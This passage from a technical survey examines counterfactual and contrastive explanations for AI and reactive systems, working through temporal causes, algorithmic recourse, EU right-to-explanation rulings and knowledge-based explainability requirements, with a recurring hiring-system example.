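If an antecedent has n parts, with n at least three, we have to test all 2ⁿ − 2 smaller combinations. Dropping only one part at a time can miss superfluous parts. Suppose again that the recruiter wanted a woman for sales. The antecedent "she had applied in sales, she had been a man and the recruiter had wanted a man" leads to an offer, but no longer does if we drop any one part. Yet applying in sales would have been enough alone, because the other two changes cancel each other out. Testing each part only on its own can also miss superfluous parts. If the recruiter wanted a man for sales, the third part of "she had applied in sales, been a man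 and faced a recruiter who wanted sales" is superfluous, although none of the three parts is enough alone.

In the hiring system, the combinations of attribute values that pass are exactly those we can read off the closest traces with an offer. This is because, if only some of the changes in such a trace were enough for an offer, the trace with just those changes would be closer and would also have an offer. When the recruiter wants a man for sales, there are three ways to make the fields match and two ways to make the genders match, so there are six explanations. Three of them leave the applicant's gender unchanged, which matters if her ordering makes changes of gender inaccessible.

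The result of the test depends on how we write the antecedent. "Neither in IT nor in accounting" means the same as "in sales", but it has two parts, "not in IT" and "not in accounting". In round 0 of t, it fails the "might" version of the test because the first part alone might have led to an offer. It passes if we use "would" throughout, which is another reason to prefer "would" here.

### Miller's definition

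Miller defines contrastive causes with structural equations and Halpern's actual causes. Let X be a group of variables that have the values x in the actual case. The pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩ is a contrastive cause of "P rather than Q" under these conditions:

1. X = x is part of an actual cause of P.
2. Q is false.
3. Some hypothetical setting of variables makes X = y part of an actual cause of Q.
4. Every variable in X has different values in x and y.
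5. No larger group of variables meets the other conditions.

Under Miller's definition, there are two explanations for why the program answered "bee" rather than "fly", each a pair of contrasting features: the animal has a stinger instead of none, and it has four wings instead of two.

However, neither difference alone would have made the program answer "fly." It answers "unknown" for any animal that does not match its table, including one with a stinger and two wings. The counterfactual "If it had had two wings, the program would have answered 'fly'" is therefore false, and only the two changes together meet the conditions for closest traces. An explanation that mentions only the wings may satisfy someone who is puzzled about them, but someone who wants the program to answer "fly" needs to know both changes.

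Condition 3 also allows unhelpful answers. In round 0 of t, ⟨she applied in IT, she applied in accounting⟩ qualifies as a contrastive cause of getting no offer, because applying in IT was a cause of the rejection and applying in accounting would be a cause of an offer in a hypothetical case where the recruiter wants an accountant. But the recruiter wanted sales in t, and still does on the closest trace where she applies in accounting, so she gets no offer there either. Miller's informal description would exclude this pair because it requires the minimum number of changes that would bring about the foil, but the formal conditions don't include that requirement.

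Miller proves that his account of contrastive explanation has an equivalent form in which we partly explain the fact, partly explain the foil in a hypothetical case, and keep the variables whose values differ. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) generalises this form to work with other definitions of non-contrastive explanation. The result is simpler, but a contrastive explanation is then only as good as the non-contrastive definition it uses.

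A weakness of closest-trace semantics is that some of the changes it finds would have produced the foil but are not differences between the things the questioner is comparing. Suppose Johnson and Christie both took steroids and Johnson won their race. "If Johnson had not taken steroids, Christie would have won" may well be true, so it meets the three conditions for explaining why Johnson won rather than Christie. Lipton would reject this explanation, because the steroids explain Johnson's win over Christie only if Christie took none. Similarly, "if the other candidate had not applied, you would have got the job" can be true without identifying a difference between the two candidates.

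### Comparing two runs

An applicant may instead ask why she was rejected when somebody else got an offer. Here Q actually happened, but in another run. Miller calls such questions bi-factual and, following the philosopher Petri Ylikoski, calls Q a surrogate instead of a foil. He cites a study in which clinicians who used an AI system for diagnosis in intensive care wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. In 2021 he knew of no work on explainable AI that addressed such questions.

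His definition is simpler for two runs, because neither is hypothetical. X = x must be part of an actual cause of P in one run, X = y must be part of an actual cause of Q in the other, and every variable in X must have different values in the two runs. Suppose a woman applies in IT and is rejected by a recruiter who wants a woman for sales. In another run, a man applies in sales and gets an offer from a recruiter who wants a man for sales. The runs differ in the applicant's field and gender and in the gender the recruiter wants. Only the field belongs in the answer, because the other two did not cause the rejection.

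Lipton explains that we compare Smith with Jones because we cannot observe the ideal comparison, a Smith who never fell ill. Comparing him with Jones also holds fixed everything they have in common, even things the questioner doesn't know about.

On traces, we can get this effect by treating any alternative that changes something the two runs share as inaccessible. For example, we can compare round 0 of t with round 1, when a woman applied in sales and got an offer. The recruiter's preference was the same in both rounds, so every accessible alternative must preserve it. Of the three explanations for round 0, only "if she had applied in sales" remains. However, a YLTL formula cannot refer to the second run, so the modeller has to encode the shared facts in the ordering.

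Miller also covers two runs of different models, as when a bank retrains its system and an applicant's result changes. The explanation may then involve an equation instead of a variable. A similarity ordering compares traces of a single system, but the modeller can combine both versions into one system and use a proposition to indicate which version is in use.

### Nearest inputs and recourse

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell brought counterfactual explanations to a wide audience in machine learning with *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Given a model f, an input x and a desired output y′, they search for an input x′ that minimises

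λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where d is the distance between the inputs, and a large λ forces the output close to y′. According to Miller, they argued that people could use such explanations to understand and contest decisions without anyone having to reveal the mechanism behind them.

The nearest input is much like a closest trace with a single step. The main difference is that the distance adds up changes to different features, so a small change to one feature can be preferred to a large change to another. The subset ordering never ranks such changes against each other, so it usually leaves more explanations to choose from.

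The nearest input can mislead people who want to act on the explanation. In *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera imagine a bank that approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus five times her account balance reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has a balance of $25,000, so her total is $200,000. If only one feature changes, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But 30% of her salary goes into the account, so a salary of $85,000 would raise her balance to $28,000, which would be enough. If the model includes the savings rule and the ordering compares traces by salary but not by balance, "if your salary had been $85,000, the bank would have approved the loan" is true on the closest traces.

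A recourse explanation should also mention only things the person can change. Finkbeiner and Siber describe a variant of the hiring system in which no applicant can obtain the qualifications for accounting. If the recruiter wants an accountant, the applicant could not have done anything to get an offer. "If you had applied in accounting, you would have had an offer" is then vacuously true, but the "might" condition excludes it. The remaining explanations all involve a different choice by the recruiter.

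An explanation of a past rejection is also not advice for the next attempt. Applying in sales would have brought an offer in round 0 of t, but in the hiring system any preference can follow any other. If the recruiter had wanted an accountant in round 1, an applicant who followed the explanation and applied in sales would have been rejected again.

### When to act, and what follows

A single input cannot represent timing. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) gives the example of a Dutch auction, in which the price falls at every step and the first bidder wins, with ties broken at random. The auction is open at steps 0, 1 and 2, and Bidder 2 wins by bidding at step 1, before Bidders 1 and 3 bid at step 2.

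Bidder 1 asks why she lost rather than won. Let the ordering track everybody's bids but not how a tie is resolved.

| If Bidder 1 had also bid at … | She would have won | She might have won |
|---|---|---|
| step 0 | true | true |
| step 1 | false | true |

If the losing bidder had bid at step 1, she would have tied with Bidder 2, so there are two equally close traces and she wins on only one of them. The explanation is that she should have bid earlier, which no list of the bidders' attributes would have revealed. Bidding earlier in a Dutch auction also means bidding a higher price.

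The consequent can also describe what happens long after the change. For example, "if she had applied in sales in round 0, there would have been an offer in every round" is true because every later round of t has an offer anyway.

### Contrasting plans

Questions of the form "why didn't you do X?" have a long history in AI. Miller notes that the expert system MYCIN already accepted them. For a planner, the foil X is often a temporal property, such as delivering one parcel before another.

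In *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, Kasenberg and colleagues (2020) consider agents whose objectives are LTL formulas. To explain why an agent's behaviour has a certain property, they look for the best behaviour that lacks it and report which objectives the agent would then have failed.

This alternative is the best one available, not the one most similar to what the agent did. It still fits Lewis's framework if the agent's plan was optimal, because ranking plans by how well they meet the objectives then puts no plan ahead of the actual one, as a similarity ordering requires. Under this ranking, "If the agent had delivered parcel B first, it would have missed the deadline" is true if the best plans that deliver B first all miss the deadline. If one of these plans is as good as the actual plan, the agent had no reason to prefer either.

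Eifler and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, work out which properties of plans exclude one another. A user who asks why the plan lacks property p may learn that every plan with p lacks some other property q. This is a strict conditional because it covers all plans, not only the closest ones. When true, it is more informative than a conditional about the closest plans, but a single plan with both properties, however unusual, makes it false.

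### Do people benefit from the closest alternative?

The closest alternative may be odd, such as an input unlike anything in the model's training data. Some researchers therefore generate only "plausible" counterfactuals, which resemble the data. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, compared the two kinds in a game where novice players had to work out which combinations of plants were good food for imaginary animals. As feedback, one group saw the closest combination that would have given a better result, and the other saw a plausible one.

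Players who saw the closest combinations learned more than the other group, probably because a small change makes it easier to see which plant mattered. The two groups did not differ in how they rated the experience in a survey after the game, so asking users which explanations they like may not reveal which ones help. But the players were learning a rule over many rounds of an abstract game, whereas a rejected applicant usually gets one explanation of one decision and may care more about whether the alternative is realistic.

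### A legal right to an explanation

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit standing as insufficient. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight when calculating her score.

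Knowing that the weights were equal isn't enough to work out what would have changed the decision in her case. She would also need to know her values, how the company scored them and what score the operator required. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought the company should disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the information.

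The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach, summarised in its *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, so it recommends counterfactuals but does not require them. A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets must give it to the responsible authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

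Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates a related right to an explanation. It applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment and credit scoring. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but the article does not mention counterfactuals.

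A closest-trace explanation could fall short of the Court's standard even if it is true and has no unnecessary parts. The woman in round 0 of t would not learn from "If you had applied in sales, you would have had an offer" that the recruiter also selected by gender. Her gender already matched, so it did not have to change, and the test for unnecessary parts removes it from the explanation. To learn that the recruiter used gender, she would also have to be told that if she had applied in sales and been a man, she would still have been rejected.

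## Temporal causes and how they are computed

When an applicant in the hiring system asks why she got no offer in round 0, we can list the three closest traces with an offer. But if someone asks why the elevator that alternates between up and down forever never reaches the top, there are infinitely many closest traces to list, one for each downward move it could have reversed. We can cover them all with a temporal cause, which here is that the elevator moved down at every odd step. An algorithm can compute a temporal cause from the system, the trace and the outcome, without anyone proposing an antecedent first.

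### Three conditions

A temporal cause is a set C of input sequences, which a formula or an automaton can describe. The outcome to explain is the effect, and the similarity ordering compares traces only by their inputs. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Temporal Causality*, call C a cause of the effect on the actual trace if it meets three conditions:

1. The actual inputs belong to C, and every trace of the system with these inputs has the effect.
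2. For every input sequence outside C, there is one at least as close to the actual inputs that is also outside C and on which the effect can fail.
3. No smaller set contained in C meets the first two conditions.

If there are closest sequences outside C, condition 2 means that the effect can fail on all of them.

Carelli and colleagues illustrate the definition with a system that has one input, i, and one output, o. Once i has occurred twice at most two steps apart, o comes on and stays on. On the actual trace, i occurs at steps 0 and 1:

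{i}{i, o}{o}^ω

The effect is G F o, "o holds infinitely often". Here are four candidates for its cause:

| Candidate | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i occurs twice, at most two steps apart | met | met | not met |
| i occurs at step 0 | met | met | not met |
| i occurs at steps 0 and 1 | met | met | met |
| i occurs at steps 0 and 1 but not at step 2 | met | not met | – |

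The third candidate meets condition 2 because any sequence outside it lacks i at step 0 or step 1. Removing only that i from the actual inputs gives a sequence that is at least as close to the actual one and has only one i, so o never comes on. The first two candidates are too large because each contains the third. The fourth is too small because it excludes the sequence with i at steps 0, 1 and 2. The only closer sequence is the actual one, and o comes on in both.

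### The largest downward-closed set

A set of input sequences is downward closed if, whenever it contains a sequence, it also contains every sequence at least as close to the actual one. Finkbeiner and colleagues proved that the cause is the largest downward-closed set on which the effect always holds:

C = {ρ : every system trace σ with σ ≤ ρ has the effect}

To see why, call a sequence safe if every trace at least as close to the actual one has the effect. A cause C must contain every safe sequence, because condition 2 requires a trace without the effect at least as close as any sequence C leaves out. C also cannot contain an unsafe sequence. If it did, some trace σ without the effect would be at least as close as that sequence, and we could remove from C every sequence at least as far away as σ. Condition 2 would still hold, with σ as the alternative for everything removed, so C would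 not be minimal. There is therefore at most one cause, and there is none only if the actual inputs could also have led to a trace without the effect.

In the example, the trace {i}{}{i, o}{o}^ω has the effect, because i occurs at steps 0 and 2, but it is not in the cause. Compared with the actual trace, it lacks i at step 1 and has an extra i at step 2. Removing only the extra i gives {i}{}^ω, where o never comes on.

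To compute the cause of the rejection in round 0 of the hiring example, we treat both sides' choices as inputs. A sequence lies outside the cause if it contains all the changes of one of the three closest traces with an offer. So the cause is that the applicant did not choose sales, the recruiter did not want IT, and they did not both choose accounting. Negating this cause gives the antecedent the applicant lacked: "if you had applied in sales, or the recruiter had wanted IT, or both of you had chosen accounting, you would have had an offer". Since the cause is as small as possible, this antecedent is as weak as possible, as in Finkbeiner and Siber's minimal operators.

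### From checking causes to computing them

*Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems*, by Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, introduced temporal causes in 2022. One of its examples is an arbiter, which grants clients access to a shared resource. A badly designed arbiter may grant access to each client in turn, even without a request. If client 1 makes a request and gets a grant on a trace of this arbiter, removing the request leaves the grant in place, so the request did not cause it. In a working arbiter, removing the request also removes the grant.

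They also allowed for contingencies, as Halpern does. Suppose client 1 makes requests at steps 0 and 1 and gets a single grant at step 1. Without the first request, the second would have led to a grant one step later. If a contingency lets us reset that later output to its actual value, there is no grant at all, and the first request counts as the cause. The 2024 algorithm works with or without contingencies.

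The original second condition required the effect to fail on the closest input sequences outside the candidate cause C. It was therefore vacuously true when no closest sequences existed, as with the candidate "infinitely many requests" on a trace with a request at every step. To fix this, Coenen and colleagues compared two alternatives only if they violate the candidate at the same positions. Traces on which the requests stop at different times are then incomparable, and each can be closest. However, the ordering now depends on the candidate, and even on how its formula is written.

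They could check a proposed cause but not find one. Checking requires comparing traces with each other, and they proved that testing each trace separately is not enough. Their proof uses two systems. In the first, the effect is unavoidable, so the candidate is not its cause. The second has all the traces of the first plus some on which the effect fails, and there the candidate is the cause. If every trace of the second system passes a test, so does every trace of the first, so any test that correctly accepts the candidate in the second system also wrongly accepts it in the first.

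In 2023, Raven Beutner and colleagues built CATS, a tool that takes a user's sketch of a cause and tries formulas in its gaps. CATS is certain to find the cause only if "next" is the only temporal operator in the effect. The 2024 method works for every effect that a Büchi automaton can express, which includes all LTL formulas. This method can use the plain subset ordering because its second condition does not need closest traces.

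### Building the cause automaton

A Büchi automaton has finitely many states and reads an infinite sequence one step at a time. It may have several possible runs on the same sequence, and it accepts if at least one of them visits an accepting state infinitely often. The algorithm first builds an automaton for the sequences outside the cause, those with a trace at least as close that lacks the effect:

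1. Start with an automaton for the similarity ordering. It reads the actual, the closer and the farther trace side by side. The subset ordering needs only one state, because the automaton just checks at each step that every change on the closer trace is also a change on the farther one.
2. Take the automaton for the effect, make it read the closer trace, and complement it, so that it accepts when the effect fails.
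3. Intersect the two automata.
4. Combine the result with the system, so that the closer trace has to be a possible run, and then delete the closer trace's labels. What remains accepts a pair of actual and farther traces if some suitable closer trace exists.
5. Complement this automaton. It now accepts if no such closer trace exists.
6. Combine it with the actual trace, which must be lasso-shaped, and delete that trace's labels too. The remaining automaton reads only input sequences and accepts exactly those in the cause.

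In the example, the automaton from step 4 accepts the actual trace paired with {i}{}{i, o}{o}^ω, because {i}{}^ω lies between them. Step 5 therefore excludes that pair.

Complementing a Büchi automaton can make it exponentially larger. The algorithm does this twice, so the cause automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the effect. If the effect is given as an LTL formula, one can negate the formula instead of doing the first complementation, but translating the negated formula into an automaton also takes exponential space in the worst case.

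Finkbeiner and colleagues implemented the algorithm in a tool called CORP. They compared the subset ordering with an extended version that guarantees closest traces, on arbiters where every client makes a request at every step. The effect in this table is that client 0 gets infinitely many grants:

| Clients | System states | Extended ordering | Subset ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.11 s, 12-state cause | 0.11 s, 4-state cause |
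| 3 | 11 | 2.04 s, 215-state cause | 0.16 s, 24-state cause |
| 4 | 46 | over 60 s | 33.22 s, 214-state cause |

The cause is always that client 0 makes infinitely many requests. But CORP returns the cause as an automaton, and the researchers had to work out the short formula by hand. Most people would not understand the cause from a 214-state automaton, so the tool still lacks an important last step, converting the automaton into a short formula.

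CORP can also check a proposed cause by computing the real one and testing whether the two are equivalent. It took 0.11 seconds on each of six problems from the CATS benchmarks, while CATS took between 0.72 and 22.84 seconds.

In another experiment, a neural network had designed circuits that violated their specifications. One circuit was supposed to turn on output o₄ infinitely often if and only if input i₂ stayed on until i₀ came on. For a trace that broke this rule, CORP found a cause consisting of four facts: i₀ was off at steps 0 and 1, i₂ was off at step 1, and i₀ was on at step 2. Changing any one of them would have avoided the violation.

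### Does the cause resemble the effect?

We usually expect a cause to come no later than its effect. Beutner and colleagues showed that this holds for effects whose only temporal operator is "next". If such an effect extends at most n steps ahead, so does its cause. But properties such as "infinitely many requests" and "infinitely many grants" have no meaningful order in time, so Carelli and colleagues instead asked whether the cause belongs to the same class of temporal properties as the effect.

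| Class | Characteristic | Example of an effect | Cause in the same class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | any violation shows within finitely many steps | client 0 never gets a grant | always |
| Guarantee | success shows within finitely many steps | client 0 gets a grant at some point | always |
| Recurrence | something happens infinitely often | client 0 gets infinitely many grants | always |
| Persistence | something fails only finitely often | from some step on, client 0 gets every grant | not always |
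| Obligation | combines safety and guarantee with "and", "or" and "not" | no error ever occurs, or an alarm sounds at some point | not always |

The first three examples of causes come from arbiters. If an unfair arbiter always puts another client first, client 0 never gets a grant because the other client makes a request at every step. In a working arbiter, client 0 gets a grant at some point because it makes a request at some point, and it gets infinitely many grants because it makes infinitely many requests.

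For guarantee effects, a finite prefix of a sequence's inputs is enough to place it in the cause, because each step offers only finitely many choices. Suppose a sequence is in the cause, so that every trace at least as close achieves the effect after finitely many steps. If these traces had no common deadline for achieving the effect, we could piece together a trace, also at least as close, that never achieved it. So there is a common deadline, and the sequence's inputs up to that deadline are enough.

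The counterexample for obligation and persistence uses a system where one proposition p can be true or false at every step. On the actual trace, p always holds. The effect is "p always holds, or p is absent at some step and present at the next":

G p ∨ F(¬p ∧ X p)

The effect fails only on traces where p holds for some number of steps, possibly none, and then never again. If p holds only finitely often on a trace, making p hold at every step before its last occurrence gives a closer trace on which the effect fails, so the original trace is not in the cause. If p holds infinitely often, it also holds infinitely often on every closer trace, so the effect holds on all of them. The cause is therefore G F p. This is a recurrence property but neither an obligation nor a persistence property, although the effect is both.

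The example also shows that condition 2 is weaker than it looks. It requires only that, however close we get to the actual trace, there is a trace at least as close on which the effect fails. This is Lewis's original "might" clause, which also appeared in the encoding of Halpern's definition. In the example, condition 2 holds even though the statement "if p had held only finitely often, the effect would have failed" is false under Universal Would. Given any trace where p stops for good, we can get closer to the actual one by leaving p out for one step and restoring it at the next, which brings the effect back. Condition 2 and the "would" statement differ only when there are endless chains of closer traces.

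### How large a cause can be

Carelli and colleagues proved that a doubly exponential cause is sometimes unavoidable, even for safety and guarantee effects. In their construction, the system may output any sequence of bits, whatever its input. The effect holds if the output does not keep repeating the same block of n bits, if the repeated block appears somewhere in the input, or in some other cases. An automaton whose number of states is proportional to n can check this.

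An input sequence is in the cause only if the effect holds whatever the system outputs, so the input must contain all 2ⁿ possible blocks. An automaton that checks this by tracking which blocks have appeared so far must distinguish 2^(2ⁿ) sets, or about 4.3 billion for n = 5. A nondeterministic automaton can be somewhat smaller, but its size still grows doubly exponentially.

The size of the system matters more in practice than the size of the effect, because systems are usually much larger. The worst case grows only singly exponentially with the number of system states, n. It is on the order of 2ⁿ for safety and guarantee effects and 3ⁿ for recurrence effects. For persistence effects, the exponent grows like n log n.

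### Sufficient reasons

*Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) defines a sufficient reason as a set of facts about the actual inputs that guarantees the effect, meaning that every trace sharing those facts has the effect. Each fact is about one proposition at one step. A sufficient reason is minimal if no fact can be dropped. In the story of Suzy and Billy, "Suzy threw" and "Billy threw" are each a minimal sufficient reason for the bottle to shatter. Unlike Halpern's definition, minimal sufficient reasons therefore do not identify whose rock shattered the bottle.

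Some effects have no minimal sufficient reason. If client 0 makes a request at every step, any infinite subset of its requests guarantees infinitely many grants, so we can always drop one more request. Temporal sufficient reasons, which are input properties that hold on the actual trace and guarantee the effect, avoid this problem. The minimal one is the weakest such property, which is the set of all input sequences that produce the effect. This set is the same for every trace on which the effect occurs, so it describes how the system works in general and no longer focuses on what happened in this run.

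A temporal sufficient reason is also faster to compute than CORP's cause, because it doesn't require a second complementation. On 11 benchmarks, the prototype took 12 to 13 milliseconds, compared with 72 to 81 for CORP. In one benchmark, the effect was an error at step 2. CORP's cause was that input a occurred at step 0, while the temporal sufficient reason was that a occurred at step 0 or step 1.

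Since the effect holds throughout a temporal cause, the cause should always imply the temporal sufficient reason, but in two of the reported results it does not. For a grant at step 1, for example, CORP returned "a request at step 1", while the prototype's result also required that there be no requests at step 0. This is probably because the benchmark system never accepts requests at step 0, although the paper's definitions assume that every input is possible.

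Frenkel and Rutman Moshe also define minimal contrastive explanations, which are the closest traces without the effect. The temporal cause excludes these traces and all traces that are farther away.

### Explanations on finite traces

Many records, such as the log of a hospital stay, are finite and come without a model of the system that produced them. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) explains why such a trace satisfies or violates a formula. The alternatives to the trace are all traces of the same length, so the formula must include any rules of the system.

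An abductive explanation is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the result when we hold them fixed and let everything else vary. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of facts that we must allow to change to make the opposite result possible. In one example, a delivery robot must serve every request and must charge immediately after its battery runs low. On a two-step trace, the battery is low at the last step. That fact alone is an abductive explanation of the violation, because there is no next step in which to charge.

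In the following table, we apply all these methods to the system where o comes on once i has occurred twice within two steps. For the finite-trace methods, we keep only the first four steps and write the condition on i as a formula.

| Method | i only at steps 0 and 1 | i at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal cause | i at steps 0 and 1 | i twice, at most two steps apart |
| Minimal sufficient reason | i at steps 0 and 1 | any two i's at most two steps apart |
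| Minimal temporal sufficient reason | i twice, at most two steps apart | i twice, at most two steps apart |
| Minimal contrastive explanation | the trace without i at step 0, or without i at step 1 | infinitely many traces, such as i at every third step |
| Abductive, four steps | i at steps 0 and 1 | five pairs: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3 |
| Contrastive, four steps | i at step 0, or i at step 1 | i at steps 1 and 2; at 0, 1 and 3; or at 0, 2 and 3 |

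In the last two rows, each contrastive explanation contains at least one fact from every abductive explanation, and no proper subset of it does. The same holds with the two kinds swapped. Fionda and colleagues show that this duality always holds on finite traces, so a program can search for both kinds together.

On infinite traces, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe prove only that a minimal contrastive explanation changes at least one fact in every minimal sufficient reason. Full duality seems to be lost because of the endless chains. For "infinitely many grants", there are no minimal sufficient reasons and no closest traces without the effect, which are what the duality relates. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe instead attribute the loss to the system, which restricts the possible traces. That seems a weaker explanation, because a deterministic system and a formula together assign "yes" or "no" to each input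 sequence, as a classifier does.

Fionda and colleagues tested their method on 3,422 problems from six real event logs, five about university travel and payments and one about patients with sepsis. Within a ten-second limit, it found all explanations for about 30% of the problems. The median time to the first abductive explanation was 0.09 seconds, and to the first contrastive one, 0.41 seconds. When the search finished, the median abductive explanation had 4 to 6 facts, depending on the log, and the median contrastive one had 12 to 20.

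A trace can also have a great many contrastive explanations. If it breaks N separate rules of the form "whenever a happens, b happens next", each rule can be repaired by removing a or adding b, which gives 2^N explanations. An earlier tool that tries sets of changes one by one could not find any explanation within ten seconds once N exceeded 4. The new method listed all 4,096 for N = 12, but someone still has to choose which to show the user.

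## When the affected agent can know the explanation

In round 0 of the trace t, "if you had applied in sales, you would have had an offer" is true whether or not the company ever reveals what the recruiter wanted. If the company keeps this secret, the applicant cannot tell that this conditional is true and the one about accounting is false. YLTL therefore has an operator for what an agent knows. Finkbeiner and Siber use it to treat explainability as a property of a whole system. The system must let the affected agent know an explanation whenever she needs one.

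### The knowledge operator

Each agent a can observe a fixed set of atomic propositions. The formula K_a φ, read "a knows φ", is true at position i of a trace t if φ is true at position i of every trace of the system that agrees with t on a's observations from position 0 to i.

This definition gives the agent "synchronous perfect recall", meaning she remembers everything she has observed and knows how many steps have passed. This memory helps when the recruiter's preferences are connected across rounds. Suppose the recruiter secretly chose a field and a gender before round 0 and never changed them. On t, a woman applies in IT and gets no offer, and in the next round a woman applies in sales and gets one. From round 1 onwards, the applicant knows that the recruiter wants a woman for sales, so she also knows what would have worked in round 0. Because "the applicant" is a series of people, this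 example assumes that each of them remembers what the earlier ones saw. In the actual hiring system, any preference can follow any other, so this memory doesn't help.

The traces have to agree only up to position i, so what an agent knows at i cannot depend on what happens after i. It is true on t that if the applicant had applied in sales in round 0, there would have been an offer in every round. But she cannot know this in round 0, even if she has seen the recruiter's preference, because later applicants might still fail to match.

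In another respect, the definition is generous, because it considers only traces of the true system and so assumes that the agent knows all of the system's rules and everything that follows from them and her observations. A real applicant might learn that the recruiter wanted a woman for sales without knowing that a match always brings an offer. She could therefore fail to work out φ even when K_a φ is true, though if K_a φ is false, nobody could work out φ from what she has seen.

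We cannot replace the counterfactual with a material conditional (→) inside the knowledge operator. The applicant in IT knows that she did not apply in sales, so she knows both a_sales → offer and a_sales → ¬offer.

### Internal Counterfactual Explainability

Let Att(a) contain the applicant's five attribute propositions and their negations. Finkbeiner and Siber's main requirement, Internal Counterfactual Explainability (ICE), is

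G(¬offer → ⋁ K_a((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer))

where the large "or", ⋁, covers all pairs α, β from Att(a). We can read it from left to right:

- G: in every round,
- ¬offer →: if there is no offer,
- ⋁: there is at least one pair of attributes α and β
- K_a: for which the applicant knows
- (α ∧ β) ◇→ offer: that if she had had both, there might have been an offer.

The two attributes can be the same, so a pair can express a single attribute. The requirement is "internal" because the antecedent refers only to the applicant's own attributes.

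The order of ⋁ and K_a matters. ICE requires a particular pair that the applicant knows would have worked. If K_a came first, she would only need to know that some pair would have worked, even if she didn't know which, just as someone can know that a lock has a combination without knowing what it is.

ICE requires only that the applicant's observations be sufficient for her to know the explanation. The company need not write to her, but a letter would be one way to meet this requirement, and we could model it as one more observable proposition.

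As written, ICE fails on Finkbeiner and Siber's own version of the hiring system, whatever the applicant can see, because all their traces begin in an extra state in which nobody applies and there is no offer. No trace has an offer at position 0, so no antecedent can lead to one there. The system can also return to this state later, and ICE is then too easy to satisfy. If a woman had applied in sales in such a round, the recruiter would also have had to choose something, and might have chosen a woman for sales. The applicant knows this without having learned anything about the recruiter. Restricting ICE to rounds in which somebody applies solves both problems. The formula needs no change for the simplified system used here, because somebody applies in every round.

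### Showing or hiding the recruiter's preference

Suppose first that the applicant sees the recruiter's preference once both have chosen. In round 0 of t, she sees that the recruiter wanted a woman for sales. Every trace she considers possible has the same round 0, and on each of them a woman applying in sales would have received an offer, so she knows this explanation. After any other rejection, she can likewise take α and β to be the field and gender the recruiter wanted, so the system satisfies ICE.

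Now suppose that she sees only her own attributes and whether there is an offer. When a woman applies in IT and gets no offer, she can rule out only that the recruiter wanted a woman for IT. Five possibilities remain:

| The recruiter may have wanted | To get an offer, she would have had to change |
|---|---|
| a woman for accounting | her field, to accounting |
| a woman for sales | her field, to sales |
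| a man for accounting | her field, to accounting, and her gender |
| a man for sales | her field, to sales, and her gender |
| a man for IT | her gender |

For ICE to hold, a single pair of attributes would have to work in all five rows. In the last row, the applicant has to be a man to get an offer. Closest traces change her gender only if the antecedent requires it, so the pair would have to include "is a man" or "is not a woman". But then she would get no offer in the first two rows, where the recruiter wants a woman. So no pair works in every row, and the system does not satisfy ICE.

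When there are fewer possibilities, an applicant can work out the explanation from the rejection alone. Suppose everyone knows that the recruiter always wants either a woman for sales or a man for IT, but not which. If a woman applies in sales and gets no offer, she can infer that the recruiter wanted a man for IT. She then knows that she would have received an offer if she had applied in IT as a man.

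However, this works only if she chose one of the two combinations. A woman who applies in accounting learns nothing from her rejection, because both preferences remain possible. No pair of attributes fits both, since one requires a woman and the other a man. The system satisfies ICE only if applicants, too, are limited to these two combinations.

### Weaker and broader requirements

An applicant may not need to know exactly which attributes would have worked. Finkbeiner and Siber therefore define Weak Counterfactual Explainability, which requires the following after every rejection:

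K_a((⋁ (α ∧ β)) ◇→ offer)

They state that every system satisfying ICE also satisfies this requirement. As printed, this claim is false. The antecedent is now "she had some pair of attributes", which is always true. For example, the person in round 0 of t was a woman in IT. The actual trace therefore satisfies the antecedent, and only traces with the same choices can be equally close. None of these traces has an offer in that round, so the conditional is false after every rejection.

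A hiring system can therefore satisfy the printed formula only by never rejecting anyone. The system that shows the recruiter's preference satisfies ICE but not this supposedly weaker formula. The formula actually implies ICE, at least when the choices determine the outcome, because a system that never rejects anyone satisfies ICE trivially.

We can repair the formula by moving the "or" outside the counterfactual but keeping it inside the knowledge operator:

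K_a(⋁ ((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer))

ICE now implies the weak requirement, since someone who knows that a particular pair might have worked also knows that some pair might have. The converse fails in the system with the hidden preference. The applicant does not know which of the five rows is actual, but each row has a pair that would have brought an offer. This fits Finkbeiner and Siber's description of her as knowing only that she should have done something differently.

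The repair "if she had chosen anything else, she might have had an offer", which might seem more natural, can fail even when she can see the recruiter's preference. The closest ways to choose something else change either her field or her gender, not both. If the recruiter wanted a man for sales, none of these changes brings an offer.

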